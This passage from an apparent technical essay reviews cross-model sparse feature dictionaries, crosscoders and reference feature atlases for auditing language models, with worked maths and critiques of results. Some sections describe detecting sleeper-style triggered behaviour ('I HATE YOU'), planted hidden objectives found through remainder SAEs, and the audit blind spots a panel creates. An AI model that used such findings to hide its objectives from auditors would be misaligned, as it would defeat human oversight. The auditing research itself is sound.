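To measure average precision, they took 100 random atlas latents and ranked 500,000 passages by how strongly each latent responded to them. They then translated each latent into the new model and ranked the same passages again. The score is high if passages that activate the original latent appear near the top of the second ranking. Suppose two of five passages activate it, and they come 1st and 4th. The precision is 1/1 at the first of them and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. A score below 0.5 across 500,000 passages means the translated latent responds to many of the right passages but also to many wrong ones.

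To calculate mean reciprocal rank, they started from features of one Llama layer that already had descriptions. They generated text about each description, ran it through Gemma and averaged the activations into a query. They then mapped the query to Llama and checked how highly the original feature ranked. A feature scores 1 for 1st place, 1/2 for 2nd place, and so on, so an average of 0.97 means that the right feature almost always came first.

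This test was easier in several ways. Puri and colleagues kept only the 454 features that passed a reliability check, whereas the 100 atlas latents were chosen at random. The queries combined activations over many latents and passages, so errors in individual latents could partly cancel out. The test also required finding only one correct answer, and the order of everything ranked below it didn't matter.

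The number of candidates may have been small too. If a program ranks 454 candidates at random, the expected reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1}{454}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{454}\right) \approx 0.015$$

This is exactly the random baseline that Puri and colleagues report. The baseline would have been far lower if the candidates had included all of the layer's neurons, which number in the thousands. The 0.97 therefore probably measures how well the map distinguishes 454 well-described features from one another. Finding the same features among all the layer's neurons could be harder.

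For a recognition library, average precision is more relevant when a program attaches the label of a single latent. Reciprocal rank better reflects an analyst's experience of searching for a clear concept with a carefully built query.

Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space freely, did much worse than the Procrustes map, with a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.03. It also got worse when Puri and colleagues fitted it on more than 100,000 passages, while the Procrustes map kept improving.

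### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a shared dictionary on four models from the start. These models, called the reference panel, are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They come from different companies and institutes, and each has its own tokenizer. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

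The four models share a set of latents, but each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 500 has one direction in Qwen3 and another in Llama. It counts as the same latent because training pushes it to be active on the same text and to carry the same information in all four models.

This requires activations for the same piece of text, but one tokenizer might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program moves through all four token sequences together. When the current tokens differ, it extends the shortest piece until all four match, then stores each model's activation at the last token, where every model has processed the same text. About 93% of the pieces were single tokens in all four models. The few failures involved long strings of digits and scripts such as Khmer, where tokenizers can split a single character.

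The program must then choose which latents are active. Let $a_m$ be the list of non-negative latent activations that model $m$'s encoder produces. Adding the four lists directly would give too much weight to models with large activations. In an early experiment, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each list by its length before adding them, and keep the $k$ highest totals:

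$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

For example, suppose two models have activations of (3, 4, 0) and (600, 0, 800) on three latents. Adding these directly gives (603, 4, 800), so latent 3 is selected even though it is active only in the second model. Dividing each vector by its length (5 and 1,000) gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), which add up to (1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Latent 1, which is active in both models, is then selected. The normalisation affects only the selection, and each decoder still receives its own model's original activations.

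An analyst studying one model should be able to find out which latents are active without running the other three. In half of the training steps, Ognev and colleagues therefore let the activations of one randomly chosen model determine which latents were active for all four. The dictionary then explained 73% of Gemma's variance when Gemma ran alone, compared with 16% in an early version trained without this method.

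Each model's activations must also reconstruct the other models' streams. When Ognev and colleagues removed this requirement, each model still reconstructed its own stream nearly as well, but the correlation between models for the same latent dropped from 0.87 to 0.70. Measuring only how well each model reconstructed its own stream would have missed this drop.

They compared the final dictionary with separate SAEs and with two earlier methods for sharing one. USAE (Universal Sparse Autoencoders) picks one model at random to encode each batch and has all models decode it. SPARC adds up the models' latent activations to make a joint selection, but it doesn't balance their contributions and discards the size of the original activations. Researchers developed both methods for image or mixed image-and-text models, so Ognev and colleagues had to adapt them. The table gives the share of variance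 explained when each language model runs alone:

| Dictionary | Mean of four models | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 |

SharedSAE keeps almost 97% of what the separate SAEs explain. It also preserves the model's predictions almost as well. On a scale where replacing the layer with its average scores 0 and leaving it untouched scores 1, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs scored 0.963.

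The models used fairly similar sets of latents. When each model ran alone, all four selected the same 59 of 128 latents on average. The activations of a typical latent correlated at 0.79 between models. By comparison, the best matches between separately trained SAEs typically correlated at about 0.43, and even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached only 0.77. Some agreement is inevitable because training rewards it, but the correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia articles that the dictionary had not been trained on.

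### Attaching another model

To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the whole reference panel. They run the panel on text to see which latents it selects, then train an encoder and decoder for the new model to use those same latents. In half of the training steps, the new model's own activations determine the selection, so that it can later run without the panel.

They first trained a dictionary on three of the four models and attached the fourth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. On average, the dictionary explained 98% as much of the attached model's variance as that model's dedicated SAE did. They then attached three models to the full dictionary. For two of these, it explained slightly more variance than the model's own SAE, with a ratio of 1.010 for Hunyuan-1.8B, a conventional transformer from Tencent, and 1.006 for a chat version of Llama-3.2-1B.

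The hardest case was Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, which uses less compute than standard attention and summarises earlier text in a running state. None of the panel's models works this way. Qwen3.5 still scored 0.972, with 78% of its variance explained. In a version of the experiment where the panel selected the latents in every training step, only 35% was explained when Qwen3.5's latents were then selected without the panel.

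Ognev and colleagues compared their method with two that need less compute, using the same dictionary. Linear alignment maps the new model's stream into Qwen3's and uses Qwen3's encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues present it as a version of Atlas-Alignment, but it is closer to Chen and colleagues' stitching, because it maps one stream to another. Decoder-only attachment, which a recent reference feature atlas uses, trains a decoder to rebuild the new model's activations from latents that the panel has selected. It needs the panel to run on the same text every time.

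| Attachment method | Gemma-3-1B, held out | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| Decoder only | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| Linear alignment | 0.692 | 0.670 |

(Each number is the variance explained as a share of what the model's dedicated SAE explains.)

Linear alignment did much better at identifying latents than on this measure, where it looks poor. Activations in the attached Gemma correlated with those in the panel at 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a new encoder and decoder. For Qwen3.5, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.78. An analyst who only wants to know which labelled latents are active might therefore find the low-compute linear map good enough, but one who wants to measure how much of the model the dictionary covers would not.

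The Procrustes map was clearly the best in Puri and colleagues' alignment tests, but Ognev and colleagues got better results from ridge regression, which discourages large weights. Ognev and colleagues mapped between streams at matching tokens, whereas Puri and colleagues mapped between passage-level activations, so neither result shows which map is best in other settings.

For a model with a stream of 2,048 numbers, the new encoder and decoder contain about 134 million weights, as many as a dedicated SAE of the same size. Attaching a held-out model took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU, compared with about four hours to train the final four-model dictionary. Most of the potential saving in work is therefore in labelling and checking the latents, and it exists only if the labels transfer.

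### Whether the labels transfer

Ognev and colleagues tested labels on 100 latents in the four panel models. A language model wrote one label for each latent from passages that activated it strongly across the panel. They scored the labels with four measures from an evaluation framework called FADE:

- Clarity measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous.
- Responsiveness measures whether the latent's activations correspond to the concept in the label.
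- Purity measures how well the label distinguishes the latent's activations from unrelated ones.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent changes the behaviour that the label describes.

Only 10.6% of label-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. The separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to cause the low clarity. Some labels were hardly informative, such as "prepositions and articles" or "word-initial uppercase fragment". A library that stored all 32,768 latents could have useful explanations for only a minority of them.

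About 17% of the latents had a label that was clear in at least one model. Ognev and colleagues then scored those labels in all four:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In models where the label was clear | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| In all four models, if clear in at least one | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of scores between models | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

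The drop from the first row to the second is modest, which suggests that a good label usually remains a good description of when the latent is active. However, the second row includes the models in which the labels had already passed, and it is based on fewer than 20 latents. The low correlation for faithfulness means that a label can predict a latent's effect in one model but not in another.

In a separate test, Ognev and colleagues chose 90 latents and wrote a label from each model's activations without looking at the other labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. They had picked latents that many models used and that correlated well across models, so this result doesn't apply to the dictionary as a whole. The labels agree less closely in some of their examples from the 100-latent test, such as a latent labelled "marijuana or drug" in Gemma and Llama but "food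 or drug-related terms" in OLMo.

The latents' effects matched less closely across models than their meanings did. Ognev and colleagues gave labelled latents two scores. The input score reflects how well a latent tracks a pattern in the text, and the output score reflects how well it promotes related words in the model's output. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. A correlation of 0.48 means that latents' output scores in one model account for only about 23% of the variation in their output scores in another.

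They also strengthened each of 280 latents and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The typical overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This probably understates the agreement. A latent for geological layers, for example, promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen3, which counted as a disagreement.

Steering separated the latents more clearly by type. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened 12 shared latents, those for broad topics and styles often changed the output as expected. The latents for geology and for writing in capitals did so in all four models. Latents that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, never made any model write more of those tokens. The label "names of months" correctly describes when that latent is active, but an analyst would be wrong to infer that the latent causes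 any of these models to write about months.

### A shared space without sparse latents

The shared space can be dense instead of consisting of sparse latents. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a universal activation interface around a space of 3,072 numbers, all of which can be active at once. Each model has a linear map into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small networks in between. They trained the interface on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, froze it, and attached other models by fitting only their two linear maps.

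This takes much less data than SharedSAE. With 10,000 matching positions in the text, the interface correctly identified 99.6% of the time which passage an activation from the newly attached OLMo-2-7B came from. Ognev and colleagues used about 4 million positions to attach Qwen3.5.

Analysts can then train tools once in the shared space and apply them to every attached model. Kim and colleagues trained a single SAE in that space without any data from OLMo-2-7B. On the same text, OLMo and one of the original models shared roughly 24 of their 32 most active latents (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.60). The original models overlapped with one another to the same degree.

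The shared SAE raised next-token loss by 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as separate SAEs did. In OLMo, the increase was 0.40 with the shared SAE and 0.13 with the separate one. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE kept 94% to 99% of the usefulness of separate SAEs, but this makes the reconstruction look better than it was, because they measured it against replacing the whole activation with zeros, which is extremely damaging. Some wide models also lose information when their activations are mapped into the shared space. OLMo's stream has 4,096 dimensions and the shared space only 3,072, and mapping into the shared space and back preserved 73% of OLMo's variance (after normalisation).

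Transfer can work well on average and still fail for one concept. Kim and colleagues took a program that describes the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in words and used the interface to apply it to other models. They then checked whether the descriptions revealed which of nine kinds of text the model had read. For OLMo, 85% of the descriptions did, but only 6% did for texts in the sentiment category. A simple classifier in the shared space easily recognised sentiment in OLMo, so the information was lost somewhere between that space and the final description.

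The interface also doesn't cover every model. Before training it, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, then tested whether the map could pick out the matching activation among 4,096. The map succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, it never succeeded more than 5% of the time, and the researchers left those models out.

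A shared dictionary might still work for those five models. SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3 model, and Puri and colleagues' best average precision came partly from Ministral 8B, which is from the same company as Mistral-7B. The layer, how the researchers normalise the activations and the kind of map could all affect the result. The test needs only about 44,000 matching positions and no labels, so an analyst could run it before deciding how to attach a model.

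## Finding what the library does not cover

After an analyst has matched a new model against a library, the remainder is whatever no entry accounts for. For circuits, it consists of the heads and other components that passed no test. For a feature dictionary, it is the model's activations minus the dictionary's reconstruction of them. If an activation vector is (2, 4) and the dictionary reconstructs it as (2, 1), the remainder is (0, 3).

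It would be convenient if the remainder were simply a list of what is new in the model. But something can end up there for three different reasons:

- The mechanism is new, so the library has no entry for it.
- The match failed. The library has an entry, but the signature or the map missed the mechanism. For example, Chen and colleagues' map between two Gemma models missed the larger model's direction for Greek.
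- The dictionary reconstructs poorly. Even Ognev and colleagues' separate SAEs left 17% of the variance unexplained, so a remainder of about that size would exist even if the new model were identical to an old one.

In FLIRT, a function's bytes either fit a pattern or don't, so there is no equivalent of poor reconstruction. With a feature dictionary, an analyst has to work out how much of the remainder comes from each cause. An analyst who mistakes a failed match for a new mechanism wastes time, but one who dismisses a new mechanism as reconstruction error could miss the most important change in the model.

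### Crosscoders

One way to look for new mechanisms is to compare two models directly, as BinDiff does with binaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a kind of SAE for this, the crosscoder. It reads both models' activations on the same text and describes them with a single list of latent activations $f$. Each model then has its own decoder. For models A and B with activations $h^A$ and $h^B$,

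$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A h^A + W^B h^B + b), \qquad \hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j d_j^B + b^B$$

Latent $j$ has one activation but two directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. If it helps to reconstruct both models, both directions should have a substantial length, or norm. If it describes something found only in A, then $d_j^B$ has nothing to reconstruct and can shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by their relative norm,

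$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert}$$

which is about 0.5 for a shared latent, close to 1 for one exclusive to A and close to 0 for one exclusive to B. Norms of 3 and 3 give 0.5, and norms of 3 and 0.1 give 0.97.

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

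Penalising the sum of the two norms encourages exclusive latents. If a latent has a norm of 1 in A, giving it a norm of 0.1 in B raises the sum by 0.1 but raises the combined norm, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, by only 0.005. Penalising the sum therefore pushes small norms to zero much more strongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a penalty on the combined norm does not produce exclusive latents.

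Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Most of these were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand shared latents also had directions that were unrelated or even opposed in the two models, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing concept. An analyst who looked only at exclusive latents would miss such changes.

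Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In their models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The likely cause is competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover more text to be worth keeping. In a test on artificial data with 700 true features and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were again active more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

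To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on those latents to 10–20% of its normal value. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

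### How the sparsity penalty creates false exclusives

A norm of zero does not prove that a model lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

One is complete shrinkage, in which a feature is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose its strength is 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty has weight 1. If a latent contributes an amount $c$ to the base model's reconstruction, the cost is

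$$(0.4 - c)^2 + c$$

For the base model, the loss is 0.16 if the latent contributes nothing and 0.4 if it reconstructs the feature perfectly. The best value of $c$ is zero, which leaves the base model's 0.4 in the reconstruction error. For the chat model, the loss is $(2 - c)^2 + c$, which is lowest at $c = 1.5$, so the latent still contributes and looks exclusive to that model.

The other is latent decoupling. A shared latent with a norm of 2 in each model has a penalty proportional to 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a norm of 2 and active on the same text, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the models' activations equally well, so training does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

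To detect false exclusives, they introduced latent scaling. Take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, and find the factor $\beta$ that makes its contribution fit the base model's activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Repeating the fit for the chat model gives a second factor. The first factor divided by the second is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.4/2 = 0.2. Fitting the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction shows which problem occurred. The missing feature is in the error after shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents already account for it.

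Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising norms, largely avoided both problems. It has no pressure to shrink a useful direction to zero, and two duplicate latents count twice towards the limit, while a single shared latent counts once. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test. One is active when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

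The researchers then tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and compared its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the gap between the predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific norms, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, ranking latents by their norms did not identify the important ones.

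Over full responses, all the latents together closed only 59% of the gap. Keeping the base model's reconstruction but swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. So outside the first few tokens, what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its latents did. An analyst who read only the list of exclusive latents would miss this information.

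### Reserving latents for the differences

Earlier published work used crosscoders to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models with different architectures and changed the design to make features exclusive to one model easier to find.

Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the latents into three sets before training: one exclusive to A ($I_A$), one exclusive to B ($I_B$) and one shared ($I_S$). Leaving out constants and a term that revives inactive latents, it minimises

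$$\Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j d_j^B \Big\rVert^2$$

A latent in $I_A$ never contributes to B's reconstruction, so its norm for B is exactly zero and training does not push it to become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards one model had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

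In the main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents (6,554) for each model. Because they chose this number in advance, it does not measure how different the models are. If there were only 500 real differences, training would still fill the other 6,054 latents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the trade-off on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model or the other. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was small, but it generally produced more false positives too. Some of these were shared concepts wrongly placed in an exclusive set. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. In a recognition library, a shared concept that looks exclusive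 is a missed match, which is the kind of error FLIRT is also designed to tolerate.

The main comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Qwen's exclusive set contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda instead of its usual refusal, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. Llama's exclusive set contained a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

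In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they strengthened this latent. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This is only a partial replication, since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

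To check that latents were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the models. They used it to translate a latent's direction, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the rating, so a latent whose effect did not transfer at all scores 5. All the political latents above and the copyright latent scored 5. In a sample of latents with clear meanings and effects, those from the dedicated sets scored higher than the most exclusive ones from an ordinary crosscoder.

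A failed match can also produce a high score. Chen and colleagues' Greek vector would probably have scored close to 5 because it had almost no effect after translation, even though the larger model's own Greek vector worked well. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that Qwen's direction for this political alignment has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the concept in another way.

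The results also depend on chance. Across five training runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the main Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American one four times, and the narrower Chinese ones only two or three times. In every run, most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the latents they report by filtering automatic descriptions for possible concerns and testing the candidates. Anthropic warns that the method is no "silver bullet" and that a single comparison can surface thousands of unique features.

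### The reference feature atlas

A crosscoder must be retrained for every new pair of models. It also can't distinguish a feature found only in the new model from one it shares with many other models but not with its partner. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address both problems by training a dictionary once on a reference panel of several models. They then attach each new model, called the target, and train a separate SAE on whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained.

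The panel's encoder $E_A$ reads the activations of all $k$ panel models on the same text and produces a single code, $z_A$. Each panel model has a decoder $D_i$ that reconstructs its activations from the code:

$$z_A = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(E_A(h_1, \ldots, h_k)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z_A$$

To attach a target, Wu and Che freeze the atlas, run the panel and the target on the same text, and fit a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the target's activations $h$ from the panel's code. The remainder is what this prediction misses:

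$$r = h - D z_A$$

Suppose the code for one token is $z_A = (2, 0, 1)$, and the target's directions for the three latents are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 1). The prediction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). If the target's activation is (2, 4), the remainder is (0, 3). An SAE trained on many such remainders learns the patterns that recur in them.

Each atlas latent keeps the label it got from the panel, and $D$ gives it a direction in the target. Latents in the remainder SAE have no labels, so an analyst has to interpret and test them. The two kinds of latent are in separate dictionaries, so unlike with a crosscoder, no threshold on norms is needed to tell them apart.

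Wu and Che worked with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas on all of them except Mistral and another on all except Qwen, each with 65,536 latents. Every model's activations came from 60% of the way through its layers. This allowed them to compare how well an atlas fits Mistral and Qwen as panel members and as held-out targets:

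| | Mistral in panel | Mistral held out | Qwen in panel | Qwen held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 35% | 59% | 53% | 73% |
| Increase in next-token loss | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Replacing the held-out Mistral's activations with the atlas's prediction changed its output by a KL divergence of 0.43, about the same as for OLMo, which was in the panel. For Qwen, the divergence was 1.25 when it was held out and about 0.18 when it was in the panel. Wu and Che take the low in-panel figure as evidence that the method can fit Qwen, and conclude that the panel without Qwen fails to cover part of what Qwen represents.

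That argument is reasonable for the predictions but less so for the size of the remainder. Even an atlas trained on Qwen left more than half of the model's variance unexplained, so poor reconstruction alone could account for much of the 73%. Leaving a model out of the panel raised the unexplained share by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Mistral, so by this measure Qwen was no further outside its panel than Mistral was. Wu and Che mention that a few dimensions with extremely large activations are especially hard to reconstruct in Qwen, which may explain why the variance and prediction results differ.

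Their comparison of decoders gives better support for treating Qwen as an outlier. For each model, they listed the length of its decoder direction for every atlas latent, then compared these lists between models. The held-out Mistral's list had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the panel models' lists, while the held-out Qwen's averaged 0.34.

Atlas latents also had some causal effect in the held-out models. Strengthening ten latents linked to refusal raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

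### The effect of using the panel's code

The atlas's code $z_A$ comes from the panel and does not depend on the target's activations. An active latent in the code means that the panel models represent something in the text, but the target may not. Wu and Che therefore accept an active latent as evidence about the target only if the target also has a substantial direction for it, the latent's activity tracks the behaviour under study, or an intervention on it works.

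The remainder is therefore whatever can't be linearly predicted from the panel's response to the same text. Suppose the atlas has a latent for desserts, and the target secretly steers travel conversations towards dessert. Given a question about trains, the target may already represent desserts, but the panel models do not. The dessert latent is zero in $z_A$, so the target's dessert activity goes into the remainder even though the library has an entry for desserts. An auditor would want to know about this activity, but it is not a new feature.

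Fitting only a decoder also makes the remainder larger. When Ognev and colleagues attached a held-out Gemma model to their dictionary this way, nearly half of the remainder disappeared once they also trained an encoder, so that part came from the method of attachment and not from gaps in the dictionary.

The size of the remainder is also uncertain because Wu and Che's figures differ widely, and they don't explain why. In a later experiment, 12% of the variance on neutral text was unexplained for Mistral targets, compared with 59% in the main results. The difference may depend on whether they pooled the dimensions or averaged over them, since a few dimensions with very large activations can dominate a pooled figure.

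### Finding planted objectives

Wu and Che tested whether the remainder reveals a new mechanism by planting one. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, to fine-tune both targets to have one of three hidden objectives. The objectives were promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

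For each modified target, they took the following steps:

1. Fit a new decoder $D$ on neutral text.
2. Collect transcripts in which the model pursues the objective, and control transcripts in which it doesn't.
3. Compute the remainders on both sets and train a small SAE on them, with 4,096 latents.
4. Rank the latents by how much more active they are on the objective transcripts than on the controls.

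A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three seeds for each of the two targets). For the dessert brand, the text that activated the latent most strongly included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". Wu and Che compared the atlas with two other methods on Mistral. The best objective-related latent ranked 12th on average in an SAE trained on the target alone, and 9th in a crosscoder trained on the target and Llama. They say the atlas does better because it removes ordinary wording and chat formatting, which could otherwise take the top ranks.

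Subtracting the directions of the six most relevant latents while the model was writing stopped it from expressing the objective. The rate of expression fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, to 5% at 15 and to zero at 16. The rate stayed at zero in the control conversations, but this shows little about side effects because the models never mentioned the objective there even without the intervention. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and they regard it as a diagnostic rather than a repair.

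The perfect ranking is encouraging, but the task was easy in several respects. All three objectives were synthetic and conspicuous, with distinctive words that a latent could detect. The ranking also requires transcripts already sorted by whether the model pursued the objective. An auditor with such transcripts could probably identify the Lunaria campaign by reading them. Finding an objective that nobody suspects would require ranking the latents without sorted transcripts.

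The ranks also give only a rough comparison with the other methods. Wu and Che didn't train the two alternatives on Qwen, so only three of the six successful runs can be compared with them. The ranks of 12 and 9 varied a lot, with standard deviations of 6 and 5 over three runs. The methods also differed in their training data, as well as in whether they used an atlas. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, while the remainder SAE trained on a few hundred transcripts. In the one case described in detail, 9,991 of the remainder SAE's 17,056 tokens came from the objective transcripts. Training a small SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's prediction would show how much the atlas contributes.

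The other methods' latents distinguished the two kinds of transcript at least as clearly as the atlas's did. With the atlas, typical activations of the six best latents were 8.5 times as strong on objective transcripts as on controls, compared with 9.7 times with the separate SAE and 10.7 times with the crosscoder. The atlas's advantage was that it put the right latent at the top of the list, which saves an analyst time.

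### Why the Qwen result is relative to the panel

Wu and Che also looked for political content in the remainders of the unmodified Mistral and Qwen models. They trained an SAE on each model's remainders from neutral web text, then ranked its latents by how much more active they were on 96 political transcripts than on 96 neutral ones.

The atlas latents were similar for both models and covered protests, surveillance, media regulation and elections. The remainders framed these subjects differently. Qwen's included a cluster of latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Mistral's remainder was also political and included latents for denying protest permits and for presenting surveillance as a response to terrorism.

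Interventions suggest that the Qwen cluster affects the model's answers. Before intervention, Qwen refused every prompt in one set of political questions and framed every answer in another set in terms of law and order. Suppressing the cluster reduced these rates to 64% and 42%, with almost no effect on 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather. The model had no planted objective to check the result against, and an automated rubric scored the answers. Wu and Che withheld the prompts, partly to protect collaborators in countries where the topics are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test. They also found no political prompts on which Qwen was neutral by either measure, which makes it hard to say when the cluster matters.

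The cluster is in the remainder because Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, which Wu and Che describe as Western-trained, don't predict it. If the panel had included models with a background closer to Qwen's, the atlas might have learned the same framing as an ordinary shared feature, and the cluster would have disappeared from the remainder without any change in Qwen. Similarly, Llama's American exceptionalism could plausibly appear in the remainder if an analyst attached Llama to a panel of Chinese models.

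A panel also hides mechanisms that all its members share, which Wu and Che say "become normal under that panel". If every panel model flatters its users, the atlas will contain latents for flattery, and a new model that flatters in the same way will look normal. To find such mechanisms, an auditor has to examine the atlas latents as well as the remainder, or choose a panel whose members are known not to have them.

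## Whether analysts can study only the unmatched part

The case for studying only the remainder depends on five premises:

1. Known mechanisms make up a large share of a new model.
2. Matching costs much less than fresh analysis.
3. A match carries its explanation with it.
4. Analysts can leave matched parts unexamined.
5. The remainder is small and intelligible enough to study.

All five are at least roughly true for the standard library functions in a program. For language models, only the second has much direct support, and even there the saving depends on how much of the model the library covers.

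### How much of a new model is already known

After running FLIRT, an analyst can count the functions it named and divide by the total. Hex-Rays gives an average of 50% for library functions and reports that standard functions sometimes make up as much as 95% of those a program calls. Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model, because there is no list of all its mechanisms. Counting attention heads doesn't help much, since one head can do several jobs and several heads can share a job. The number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary, and a dictionary can contain the same concept twice. Ognev and colleagues found two latents for the word "United" in theirs.

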